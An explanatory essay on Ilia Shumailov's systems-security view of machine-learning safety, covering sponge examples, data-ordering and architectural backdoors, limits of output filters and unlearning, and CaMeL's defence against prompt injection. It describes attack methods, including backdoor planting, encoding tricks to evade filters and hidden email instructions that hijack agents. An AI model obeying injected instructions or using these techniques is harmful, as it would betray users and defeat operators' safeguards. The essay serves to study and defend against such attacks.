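# Ilia Shumailov's systems-security view of AI safety and its influence

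## Security engineering at Cambridge and the first attacks, 2020–2022

Ilia Shumailov is a computer scientist who works on the security of machine learning, which is software that learns from patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Much AI safety work focuses on the model itself. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests or add a second model to filter its output. Shumailov starts from computer security, where engineers assume that some parts of any system will fail or fall under an attacker's control. He treats the model as one of those parts, so the system around it has to provide the protection it can't. He reached this idea while looking for ways to attack models far smaller than today's, and several years later, in 2025, it led to CaMeL, a design that limits what a deceived AI agent can do.

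Shumailov took his doctorate at the University of Cambridge under Ross Anderson, a security engineer who wrote the textbook *Security Engineering*. The research foundation of Bosch, which makes car parts, including vision systems, paid for it. He then held fellowships at the Vector Institute in Toronto and at Christ Church, Oxford, according to *Ilia Shumailov*, his member page at OATML, the Oxford machine-learning group he joined in 2022. After Oxford he joined Google DeepMind. By October 2025, when he returned to Cambridge to give the talk *Is it even possible to defend AI agents against attacks in practice?* (2025), he had left DeepMind to run the AI Sequrity Company, which builds security tools for AI.

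### What security engineering asks of a system

In *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of his textbook's third edition, Anderson (2020) describes the discipline as building systems "to remain dependable in the face of malice, error, or mischance". Ordinary engineering already deals with error and mischance, but malice is harder because an adversary looks for cases the designers missed. So a security engineer begins with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can see and do. Without one, the word "secure" has no definite meaning, because a system that is safe against a stranger on the internet may be vulnerable to an employee.

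Developers usually judge a model by its average performance on ordinary test inputs. When someone is attacking the model, its worst-case performance matters instead, because the attacker will choose the worst input they can find. In a 2021 talk, *Security Engineering and Machine Learning*, Anderson said that designers should either build machine-learning systems for the worst case or limit how much computation those systems may use. He added, with some irritation, that real system engineers had known this for decades and that machine-learning enthusiasts ignored it.

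Anderson lists six meanings of the word "system", ranging from a single component, such as a smartcard, to the whole arrangement of hardware, software, staff and customers. Vendors tend to certify the component, but a business depends on the whole arrangement. He also distinguishes two terms that people often confuse. A *trusted* component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a *trustworthy* component is one that won't fail. A component can be trusted without being trustworthy, and the attacks described below suggest that many machine-learning models were in this position.

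Banks have long had that problem. Anderson writes that the main threat to a bank's bookkeeping is its own staff. About one percent of branch staff lose their jobs each year, mostly for petty dishonesty, and better hiring would not bring that figure to zero. Bookkeepers therefore match every debit with a credit elsewhere, so a clerk can move money but cannot create it, and large transfers typically need two people to authorise them. Security engineers call these compensating controls, which are safeguards elsewhere in the system that make up for a weakness nobody can remove from one component.

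Anderson also asks whether the people guarding a system have any reason to do it well. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government spent billions on screening passengers, which he considers fairly ineffective, while $100 million spent on reinforcing cockpit doors removed most of the risk. Decision makers had an incentive to prefer screening because everyone could see it. In a later chapter of *Security Engineering*, he calls incentives the most critical part of the environment in which people define security policy. Reinforced cockpit doors also still work when screening has failed, which matters for the rest of Shumailov's story.

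Security engineering usually aims to protect three properties. Confidentiality means that secrets stay with the people entitled to them. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data or with what the system does. Availability means timely and reliable access to the system. By 2020 researchers had developed many attacks on the confidentiality of machine learning, such as working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. They had developed even more attacks on its integrity. The best known were adversarial examples, inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a model mistake, say, a bird for a car. Researchers had paid much less attention to availability.

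Shumailov made attacks on availability the main contribution of his doctoral thesis, *On Security of Machine Learning* (2021). He also argued there, as he has since, that models' limitations are inherent, and that people who use models as components must understand and acknowledge those limitations and offset them with compensating controls in the larger system. A handful of attacks can show where models break and whether a fix outside the model would have caught the failure, but they cannot establish a claim about machine learning in general.

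### Sponge examples

The first of these attacks circulated in 2020 and is described in *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2021). It relies on the fact that a neural network can use very different amounts of time and energy to process two inputs of the same length. A sponge example is an input that an attacker has built to make the network use as much time and energy as possible, regardless of whether its answer is right.

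Part of the difference comes from the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Tokens are pieces from a fixed dictionary of common words and word fragments, and each one adds computation. Common words usually take one token each, and rare words break into several. The paper's example, "Athazagoraphobia", has 16 characters and becomes four tokens: *ath*, *az*, *agor*, *aphobia*. With one typing error, "Athazagoraphpbia", it becomes seven. An attacker who replaces the word with "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/", which is also 16 characters long, quadruples the model's input to 16 tokens, because no two neighbouring characters in that string form a fragment in the dictionary.

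Longer outputs also take more computation. A translation model produces its answer one token at a time, and each step depends on all the input tokens and all the output tokens so far. It stops only when it produces a token that marks the end of the sentence, so an input that leads to a long, rambling translation adds steps. The computation grows with the product of the input and output token counts, so increasing both raises it roughly quadratically.

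An input can also increase energy use through a hardware effect that doesn't depend on text. Most neural networks of the time used an operation called ReLU, which replaces every negative number passing through a layer with zero. Some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An input that produces fewer zeros (less *sparse* activations) reduces that saving.

Shumailov and colleagues considered three threat models. A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and all its weights, the numbers set by training. An interactive black-box attacker knows neither, but can send as many queries as they like and measure how long each answer takes or how much energy it uses. A blind attacker cannot take these measurements and has to reuse sponges that worked on another model. None of the three has physical access to the machine or faces a limit on the rate of queries.

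They searched for sponges in text with a genetic algorithm, which requires no knowledge of how the model works. It starts with a pool of random strings and measures the computing resources needed to process each one. It keeps the tenth that need the most, makes new strings by joining the left part of one survivor to the right part of another, changes a few words at random, and measures again. After enough rounds, the pool fills with inputs that need a lot of resources to process.

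This worked very well on language models. With white-box access, short sponge inputs raised the energy that a graphics processor used for English-to-German translation by a factor of about 28 to 31, and the time by a factor of about 24 to 26. The thirtyfold figure that people usually quote is near the top of the range. The increase was only about fourfold for English-to-French translation, and at most about twofold for a model that judged whether sentences were grammatical. Blind attacks that carried sponges over to other translation models mostly produced two- to threefold increases. Random strings also produced increases over ordinary text, more than 13-fold in one task, so even an unskilled attacker could do some damage.

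Vision models were much less vulnerable. Software normally crops or scales every picture to a fixed size before the network processes it, and an image classifier returns a single label, so an attacker cannot change the length of the input or the output. The attacker can only reduce the number of zeros in the network's computation. Sponge images raised energy use by 1 to 3 percent on a simulated chip that skips zeros, but the difference on real graphics processors was too small to observe reliably.

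The result that drew the most attention came from an attack on Microsoft's Azure translator. Shumailov and colleagues ran the genetic algorithm against it with inputs of only 50 characters, knowing nothing about its internals and using response time as their only signal. Ordinary text took about 1 millisecond on average, while the worst sponges took up to 6 seconds, or 6,000 times as long. Four separate runs all produced very slow inputs. Some of the translations were thousands of characters long, which suggests that the output loop caused most of the delay. The 6,000-fold figure compares the slowest sponge with the average ordinary request, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a typical malicious query. Nobody outside Microsoft could measure the servers' energy use, so the researchers only inferred that it rose by a similar amount. They sent Microsoft a draft before publication, and the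 company later worked with them to add sponge examples to a public catalogue of attacks on AI maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation.

The proposed defence is to limit the time or energy a model can spend on each query. Before deploying the model, its operators measure how much ordinary inputs use and set a cut-off. If a query exceeds it, the software stops and returns an error. This is a compensating control in the thesis's sense, because the model remains just as vulnerable but a control outside it bounds the harm. Limiting the number of queries would not bound the harm in the same way, because a sponge increases the time or energy each query uses.

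A legitimate text full of rare technical terms may also exceed the cut-off, and an error message is no use to a self-driving car whose vision system has to respond in time. For such cases the paper recommends designing for worst-case performance and providing a fallback, such as slowing a confused car to a stop in its lane while alerting the driver. In the slides for their 2021 conference talk on *Sponge Examples*, however, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues wrote that it was not clear how to defend systems against these inputs.

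The work on translators had shown that a few Chinese characters in a Russian text could stall a translation. Anderson recounts that another of his students, Nicholas Boucher, then looked into what else odd characters could do. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, contains letters that look identical but have different numbers, spaces of zero width, and invisible marks that reverse the direction of text. An attacker could use these to write an English email asking for a payment to account 123 that Google's translator rendered in Spanish as account 321. Anderson again proposed an ordinary remedy, which was for software to clean up its inputs before a model receives them.

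The group also tried a defence inside the model itself. Making a network robust to adversarial examples tends to damage its normal performance, so in 2020 Shumailov, Anderson and two colleagues trained networks to avoid certain internal activations and raised an alarm whenever an input produced one. Anderson compared it to teaching children good manners and then noticing when they come home from school with new words. He thought it worked rather well, but he also saw that the alarm would not help if an adversary could interfere with the training.

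### Attacks on the training process

A developer trains a neural network by showing it examples in small groups called batches. For each batch, the training software computes the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are, and the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a small step the opposite way. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. "Stochastic" means that the batches are supposed to come in random order, but few developers checked that they did. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) asked what an attacker could do by controlling only the order.

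Two batches are enough to see why order matters. Call the starting weights θ₁, the step size η, and the losses on the two batches L₁ and L₂. After the first step the weights are

θ₂ = θ₁ − η∇L₁(θ₁).

The software computes the second gradient at θ₂, because the weights have already moved. Writing that gradient in terms of the starting point gives

θ₃ ≈ θ₁ − η[∇L₁(θ₁) + ∇L₂(θ₁)] + η²∇∇L₂(θ₁)∇L₁(θ₁).

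The sum in square brackets is the same in either order, but the last term multiplies the first batch's gradient by the later batch's second derivatives, so swapping the batches changes it. Over an epoch, which is one pass through the data, there is one such product for every pair of batches. Each is small because η² is small, but there are many of them. In random order they do little systematic harm, whereas an attacker can look for an order that makes them pull the model away from the direction in which it would learn. Every picture and label is still genuine, so inspecting the dataset for tampering will reveal nothing.

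Calculating that term directly takes a lot of computation, so the attacker uses a small surrogate model instead. During the first epoch, they only observe the data and train the surrogate on it. They then rank the examples by how badly the surrogate does on them and feed them to the real model in an order that hinders training, for instance from easiest to hardest. The attacker can rearrange whole batches or, more destructively, reshuffle individual examples between batches.

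The main test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. A network called ResNet-18 reached 90.5 percent accuracy on test pictures after normal training. Reordering whole batches reduced this to between 78 and 80 percent, and reshuffling individual examples reduced it to between 26 and 31 percent, depending on the ordering rule. These figures overstate how well the attacked models did, because each is the best score from the entire run and came in the first epoch, while the attacker was still only watching. After that the models mostly did no better than guessing. A developer would notice a model that had learned nothing, so on CIFAR-10 the attack is closer to sabotage than to subversion. A shorter attack is harder to spot, and one epoch of hostile ordering early in training still left a model about 3 percentage points less accurate some 90 epochs later.

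Planting a backdoor is a subtler use of the same access. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a pattern laid over a picture, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding doctored pictures to the training data. Shumailov and colleagues found that they could imitate the effect of doctored pictures using genuine ones. A batch affects training only through its gradient, and quite different batches can have similar gradients. The attacker computes the gradient that a doctored batch would produce, draws random sets of ordinary pictures until one gives nearly the same gradient, and supplies that set for training. This goes a little beyond reordering, because some pictures may appear repeatedly and others not at all, but each is still unaltered and correctly labelled.

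With a trigger that looked like a flag laid over the picture, the backdoor worked on 91 percent of test pictures when the attacker had white-box access to the model and on 68 percent when the attacker had only a surrogate model. A backdoor planted with doctored data worked on 99 percent. Results varied considerably with the attacker's target class, and even more with the trigger. A pattern of nine white lines worked on 22 to 34 percent of pictures with white-box access and on about 16 to 18 percent without it, compared with 10 percent by chance.

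The paper calls its threat model one of the strongest in the literature. The black-box attacker needs no access to the model and no advance knowledge of the data, but does need hostile code somewhere between the stored data and the model: in the operating system, the disk, the storage manager, or the software that picks the batches. An attacker with that access could often do cruder damage. But when the model is large, different departments or companies may control these components, and a developer who checks only the data will not see the attack.

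The models were small even for 2021. Apart from ResNet-18, the experiments used ResNet-50, the image network VGG16, and a simple classifier for news articles. These networks had millions of weights, compared with billions in current language models, and were trained on the same small datasets many times over. Language models are usually trained on most of their text only about once, so an attacker who needs a first pass to study the data would have little left to reorder. Shumailov and colleagues expected the backdoor to work better with larger datasets, which give the attacker more genuine examples to choose from, but these experiments can't confirm that. Whether or not they were right, their advice was that developers should be able to show where the randomness used in SGD came from, because SGD relies on randomness just as cryptography does.

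A year later, *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a backdoor can be built into a network's structure. An ordinary backdoor is stored in the weights, so a developer who downloads a model's code, discards the weights and retrains from scratch removes it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues instead added a connection from the input picture to a late layer of the network, with a fixed detector that reacts to a tiny checkerboard and floods the layer with large numbers. The detector has no weights of its own, so retraining does not remove it. After complete retraining on photographs of celebrities, the checkerboard still reduced the model's accuracy to chance, and in one set of examples the model labelled every face as Will Smith. The attack could cause errors but could not choose which ones. A later survey, *Architectural Backdoors in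 Deep Learning* (2025), describes variants that leak or manipulate the answers of other users whose requests the model processes in the same batch. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggested a low-effort defence against their own version, which is to read the code before training and reject any network that has such a direct path from input to output.

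## The case against relying on filters and unlearning, 2022–2024

Reading the code can expose an architectural backdoor, but harmful text is harder to check for because the harm lies in its meaning. When large language models came into wide use after 2022, their developers relied mainly on model-level defences such as refusal training and filters. Some researchers also proposed unlearning, which alters a trained model so it behaves as if it had never seen certain material. Shumailov and his co-authors argued that neither filters nor unlearning could give the guarantees people wanted.

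### What a filter can't guarantee

The case against filters appeared in *LLM Censorship* (2023), by Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues. "Censorship" is their word for what a filter does, and they define a filter as a function f. If P is the set of texts that the provider permits, then

f(x) = x if x is in P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise,

where x′ is a permitted replacement such as "I am unable to answer". The provider can apply f to what users type or to what the model produces. Everything then depends on how the provider defines P. A *syntactic* rule concerns the characters themselves, such as a list of banned slurs, and ordinary software can check it. A *semantic* rule concerns meaning, for example that an answer must not explain how to commit a crime. Providers usually hand semantic rules to another language model.

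Part of the argument comes from the theory of computation. Language models write programs, and a provider may want to block any that are malware. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. A perfect malware detector, for example, could be used to tell whether any given program A finishes. One could write a new program that runs A in isolation and then does something malicious if A finishes. The detector would flag the new program only if A finishes. Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can tell whether every program finishes, so the perfect detector can't exist.

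This proof assumes computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues concede that real machines have limited memory and real prompts have limited length, so undecidability does not strictly apply to them. But they argue that checking what a program will do is still very hard, as the makers of antivirus software know. Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that blocks every program it can't verify. Such a filter would miss no harmful programs, but it would block a lot of useful code.

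Their main theorem does hold for texts of limited length. It assumes that a provider that forbids a text, such as a recipe for a poison, must also forbid an encoded copy that the user can decode. It also assumes that the model can apply any invertible encoding a user describes.

If a filter examines only the model's output and permits some texts but forbids others, some of the permitted texts can be paired one-to-one with forbidden ones. This pairing is an invertible encoding, so each permitted text in it could be an encoded forbidden text. The filter cannot determine which encodings the user knows, so it must block those permitted texts too, which is a contradiction. Only a filter that permits every text or blocks every text avoids this contradiction.

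The proof is short, and its broad conclusion depends mostly on the word "any". The pairing could match "Good morning" with a ten-page recipe, but a user with that codebook already has the recipe. In practice, an attacker needs an encoding that works without knowing the answer in advance. Ordinary ciphers tend to produce gibberish, which a filter could refuse if some false alarms were acceptable. The theorem also doesn't cover a filter that reads the request together with the answer. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think such a filter would still face the other problems they describe.

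The assumption about the model was doubtful in 2023, when language models often made mistakes when manipulating text exactly, but it has held up better than the rest. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a revised version for the machine-learning conference ICML, includes an example in which GPT-4 Turbo returned unsafe answers in encrypted form and other models did not recognise them as harmful. It also states the limits of the argument more openly than the earlier version. Attackers may never find the edge cases that Rice's theorem guarantees, so insisting that a filter can verify every text may be "an overly conservative requirement". Glukhov and colleagues were also unsure whether the AI safety community wanted guarantees or would accept good test results.

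Even a filter that judged every text correctly could fail, because harmless answers can add up to a harmful one. The parts of a harmful program often have ordinary uses, and so do the facts behind a dangerous procedure. A filter that examines one answer at a time misses harm that comes from combining answers. Glukhov and colleagues compare this to an Isaac Asimov plot in which several robots each perform an innocent-looking act and together poison a human. But the attacker has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. A model that supplies the letters of the alphabet, for example, does not help an attacker write a forbidden text, because the attacker must already know the text to put the letters in order. How much help an attacker gets therefore varies by case, and the papers do not measure it.

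Their remedies come from computer security. The provider can monitor users and set access controls, which are rules about who may use which data and tools. Software labels users and sources as trusted or untrusted, then keeps untrusted material away from anything sensitive without having to interpret it. For the most critical uses, a provider could allow only answers approved in advance, but the model would then work much like a large lookup table and lose most of its usefulness.

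These are compensating controls of the kind Shumailov had argued for in his thesis. Access controls can stop a model from deleting files or sending money, but they do much less when the harm comes from what the user learns, because the answer itself is dangerous. Monitoring is more relevant in that case, though it depends on the provider being able to link requests from the same user.

A defender of filters can accept these arguments and reply that a filter only has to make attacks more difficult. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that machine-learning filters can make a provider's defences harder to bypass. In early 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that classifiers on Claude's input and output had cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attack prompts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, while using about 24 percent more computation. Four participants in a public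 challenge that February still got past all eight levels. Anthropic added classifiers of this kind to Claude Opus 4 that May.

An attack success rate of 4.4 percent is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying until something works. How much that matters depends on the threat model. If the worry is thousands of unskilled people who give up after a few refusals, the classifier removes most of the risk. A low average success rate is much less reassuring if one success is enough to cause a disaster, or if a successful attacker can tell others how to do it. The impossibility results are a good reason to use other safeguards as well as a filter.

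### Removing knowledge from the weights

A provider that can't reliably block harmful answers might instead try to make sure the model lacks the knowledge to produce them. Unlearning, one way to do this, began as a privacy measure. European data-protection law gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, and researchers asked whether a company could remove the influence of one person's data from a trained model without discarding the model.

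*Exact* unlearning guarantees a model indistinguishable from one trained without the deleted data. The simplest method is to delete the data and retrain from scratch. Other methods organise training so that the developer has to repeat only part of it, but this is still expensive for large models. *Inexact* unlearning adjusts the existing model's weights to approximate the same result. It costs less, but the guarantee is weaker or absent.

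Shumailov questioned how anyone could check such claims. In 2022 he, Anvith Thudi and two colleagues argued that nobody can prove from a model's weights that it has unlearned data, because training with and without the disputed data can produce the same weights. The data-ordering attacks had relied on a similar fact, that quite different batches can have nearly the same gradient. An auditor therefore has to examine the procedure the developer ran. In 2024 Jamie Hayes, Shumailov and others found that common tests of inexact unlearning gave a false sense of privacy. Protection varied widely between records, and removing some could leave others more exposed.

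Those papers tested whether the data had gone. *UnUnlearning* (2024), by Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, assumes it has and considers whether that would stop the model from doing what the developer forbids. By then researchers were proposing unlearning as a way to remove knowledge about biological or nuclear weapons. Shumailov and colleagues thought this could not work on its own because of in-context learning, in which a model uses information from the prompt without any change to its weights. If a user describes the missing idea in the prompt, the model can reason with that description. They call this return of the knowledge "ununlearning".

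Their example is a toy world with six basic facts about animals: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. The model combines them into concepts:

- Cat = ear + eye + tail
- Tiger = cat + big + striped
- Zebra = big + striped + gallops

Suppose the developer forbids any reasoning about tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", so a user can tell it that an animal is a big, striped cat and then ask about that animal, and the model will be able to answer. Removing "striped" as well would prevent this, but then the model could no longer recognise a zebra. Real subjects overlap in the same way. A developer may want a model to help with school chemistry and know nothing about explosives, but understanding explosives depends on that chemistry.

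In the paper's notation, M is the original model, M̂ is the model after unlearning, and X̂ stands for the forbidden material. Ununlearning has happened when

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂),

which means that the altered model, given a suitable prompt, produces roughly what the original would have produced. Exact unlearning doesn't help. At best it yields a model that never saw the material, and such a model can still learn about tigers from a prompt.

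*UnUnlearning* is a conceptual argument and contains no experiments. It also leaves out unlearning for privacy, where the aim really is to remove a person's records and a user who types them back in learns nothing new. For dangerous knowledge, its animal example may make the attacker's job look easier than it is. A tiger can be described in one line, but a dangerous laboratory procedure may depend on hundreds of details, and a user who could supply them all would have little need of the model. The argument is strongest when the model can work out the rest from a short description or look up the missing details with a search tool. Experiments would be needed to show how often either happens.

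Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will need content filters alongside unlearning, to stop users from putting the removed knowledge back. Citing the earlier work on filters, they acknowledge that filtering has limits too. They also point out that a model's refusal to explain one recipe can show a malicious user which recipe is worth pursuing.

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) made a related case to policymakers. They distinguish *removal*, which takes the influence of particular training data out of a model's weights, from *suppression*, which keeps certain content out of its outputs. A. Feder Cooper and Katherine Lee led the project, and Shumailov was one of more than 30 authors, so the paper is better evidence that other specialists shared the concern than of his own thinking. In the paper's example, a company could remove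 every copyrighted picture of Spiderman before training and still end up with a model that can draw someone very like him, because models generalise beyond their training examples. Suppression can block some of those pictures, but no filter can control what people later do with an innocent-looking output. Bogen and colleagues still expect unlearning to have some limited uses, and they advise policymakers to treat it as one part of a reasonable best effort.

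### Evidence from filtered training data

A year later, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing ununlearning. In *Deep Ignorance*, they trained language models from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. Exact unlearning tries to produce a model that never saw the material, so this was close to the ideal case, apart from whatever the data filter missed. The models had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The stricter version of the filter dropped every document containing at least two words from a list of suspect terms, which removed a little over 8 percent of the main training documents. The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless biology.

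Filtering worked very well as a way of keeping knowledge out of the weights. The filtered models knew much less about the removed subject, and the researchers observed no loss on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best existing post-training methods. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. An attacker who wants the knowledge back has to find good training material, and the dataset used in this test, including its questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

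But filtering didn't stop models from using knowledge supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put them to the models with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one performed well. This supports the central point of *UnUnlearning*, but the test was easy because O'Brien's team had designed the questions so that a non-expert could answer them trivially from the abstract. The researchers didn't test whether the models could rebuild a whole procedure from a partial description, which would be more worrying.

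In the same experiments, a model-level defence called circuit breaking gave some protection. It trains a model so that harmful subjects scramble its internal activations, and it made the filtered models worse at using the abstracts. Like every other defence in the study, it failed when the attacker combined further training with the abstract. For a company that keeps its weights private, a model's ability to use knowledge supplied in the prompt might even be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep sensitive knowledge out of the weights and supply it from a database only to users it trusts. This would apply access control, one of the remedies in *LLM Censorship*, to a problem that unlearning alone can't solve.

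A result from October 2026, on a much larger model, was less encouraging. The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. It said it wanted to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with weights anyone can download, as Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, and a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. About five sixths of the improvement over K3 therefore remained despite the removal.

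This intervention was narrower than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The company removed material in the later stages of training, which left K3's original pretraining unchanged, and it may have missed some relevant material. Still, the result is what one would expect if hacking depends on skills that ordinary programming also needs. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and skill at finding bugs does not fit that description well.

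Moonshot's figures can't show whether the removed knowledge returns through the prompt, because the comparison changed the training data but kept the prompt the same. In every run, the model received the program's source code and a short hint, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier's (2026) summary of the company's announcement. Testing for ununlearning would require giving the released model the kind of material Moonshot removed and checking whether it regained the missing 9.5 points.

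Filtering also requires developers to know what their training data contains and where it came from, and text written by other models makes that harder. In *Nature* in 2024, Shumailov, Anderson and four colleagues described an effect they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on the first one's output, and repeated the process. Errors built up with each generation. Rare patterns vanished early, and after nine generations a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits. Keeping a tenth of the original data in each round made the damage much milder. Shumailov and his colleagues concluded that text known to come from people would become more valuable, and that developers needed ways to track where their data originated. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected the same year that the experiment's main setting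 replaced old data with new, whereas on the internet real text remains and synthetic text accumulates beside it. When they trained models on the growing mixture, the errors stayed bounded. Their result makes a general collapse look much less likely, though developers who want to keep real data in the mixture still need a way to identify it.

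## CaMeL and the security of AI agents, 2025–2026

Filters and unlearning both aim to keep dangerous answers from users. By 2025 developers were also building agents, which are language models connected to tools that read email, search files, send messages or spend money. An agent can do harm without giving anyone a forbidden answer, and the attacker may be a stranger whose message the agent happened to read. Access controls can stop this kind of harm.

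### Prompt injection and the two-model pattern

A prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise their latest emails, one of which is from a stranger and contains an instruction to delete the whole inbox. The attack succeeds if the assistant obeys, and the stranger needs no access to the user's computer or to the model.

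The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces the weakness to the way software passes text to a language model. The software joins the user's request and the email into a single sequence of tokens, and the model works out what to do from all of it. Developers can put markers around the email, but the markers are also tokens. Training can make the model less likely to obey the text between them, but can't guarantee that it won't. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that the security researcher Ariel Fogel gave the same reason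 for calling prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem at a conference in June 2026.

Many proposed defences add another model to detect injections. Willison regards a detector that catches 99 percent of them as a failure, because an attacker will look for the other 1 percent. In the abstract of a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk, Shumailov put the success rate of adaptive attacks against standard guardrails at over 90 percent. Adaptive attackers adjust their methods to the defence they face, so this figure doesn't predict how often an ordinary malicious email would succeed.

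In an earlier post, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed giving the user's request and the untrusted text to different models. A privileged model takes the request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them. If the user wants a summary of their latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it, and the controller stores it under a name such as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the result as $VAR2 and shows it to the user. The privileged model receives only the names in place of the email and its summary, so an instruction hidden in the email can't reach the model that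 could act on it.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad", because it would be hard to build and unpleasant to use. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Edoardo Debenedetti, Shumailov and eight co-authors, described another flaw, which he hadn't noticed, and introduced CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and explains that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a good plan, but the quarantined model has to read the notes to extract the address, and an attacker who can write in them can make it return a different one. The assistant then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

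In security terms, the Dual LLM pattern protects the control flow, meaning which steps run and in what order, but not the data flow. CaMeL is designed to protect both.

### One request, step by step

Willison explains CaMeL with a simpler request, in which the user wants the assistant to find Bob's address in their last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model sees this request and a description of the available tools, but it doesn't see the email. From these it writes a short program, roughly like this:

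```
message = read_last_email()
bob = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", message)
send_email(to=bob, text="Our meeting is tomorrow")
```

The program is written in a restricted form of Python, which Debenedetti and his co-authors chose because language models already write Python well. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.

On the first line, the interpreter fetches the email, which the policy always allows. It tags the contents with their source and who may read them. These tags are the capabilities in CaMeL's name.

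On the second line, the interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model to extract an email address. Suppose an attacker wrote the email and included a hidden instruction to give Bob's address as bob@attacker.example. The quarantined model may well return that address. If it does, the injection has worked and CaMeL has not detected it. But the interpreter has recorded that it derived `bob` from `message`, so it marks the address as untrusted too.

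The attack fails on the third line. Before sending an email, the interpreter checks the policy for `send_email`, which allows emails only to addresses on the user's list of trusted recipients. The forged address isn't on that list, so the interpreter either blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

This check can't verify that an address is Bob's. If Bob had just changed his address, the interpreter would block his new address too. If the attacker substituted the address of another person the user trusts, a policy this simple would let the reminder go to the wrong person. A more careful policy would also check whether the recipient is allowed to read the information in the message.

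Splitting the work between two models can also help with privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so the quarantined model might be small enough to run on the user's own machine. The company that runs the privileged model would then never see the email.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which Shumailov co-wrote, describes the guarantee more precisely. An agent has *control-flow integrity* if its tool calls stay within a program that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one. If the program for Bob's reminder has no step that deletes files, no email can make the agent delete them. CaMeL also applies its policies to every tool call. Neither protection relies on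 a model recognising an attack, so both should also work against injections nobody has thought of yet.

The guarantee holds only if the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, the interpreter works correctly, and the tags and policies reflect what the user wants to protect. CaMeL also can't prevent the privileged model from misunderstanding an honest request and writing the wrong program.

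Debenedetti and his co-authors tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks involving tools such as email and calendars. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL was much more secure than defences such as repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. Tallam and Miller put its completion rate at 67 percent in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). That figure warrants some caution because their reference list gives a different paper for CaMeL, about poisoning training data.

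### Policies, tired users and misleading text

Debenedetti and his co-authors wrote that CaMeL had not fully solved prompt injection. They acknowledged, among other problems, that somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. This worried Willison, who still found Amazon's cloud permissions system confusing after two decades of involvement in application security. Tallam and Miller, of the security company SentinelAI, expect the problem to get worse in organisations with hundreds of tools, where different teams will write inconsistent rules. They suggest a dedicated policy language with shared rules that administrators can test in one place. This would make mistakes easier to find, but someone would still have to decide who may send what to whom.

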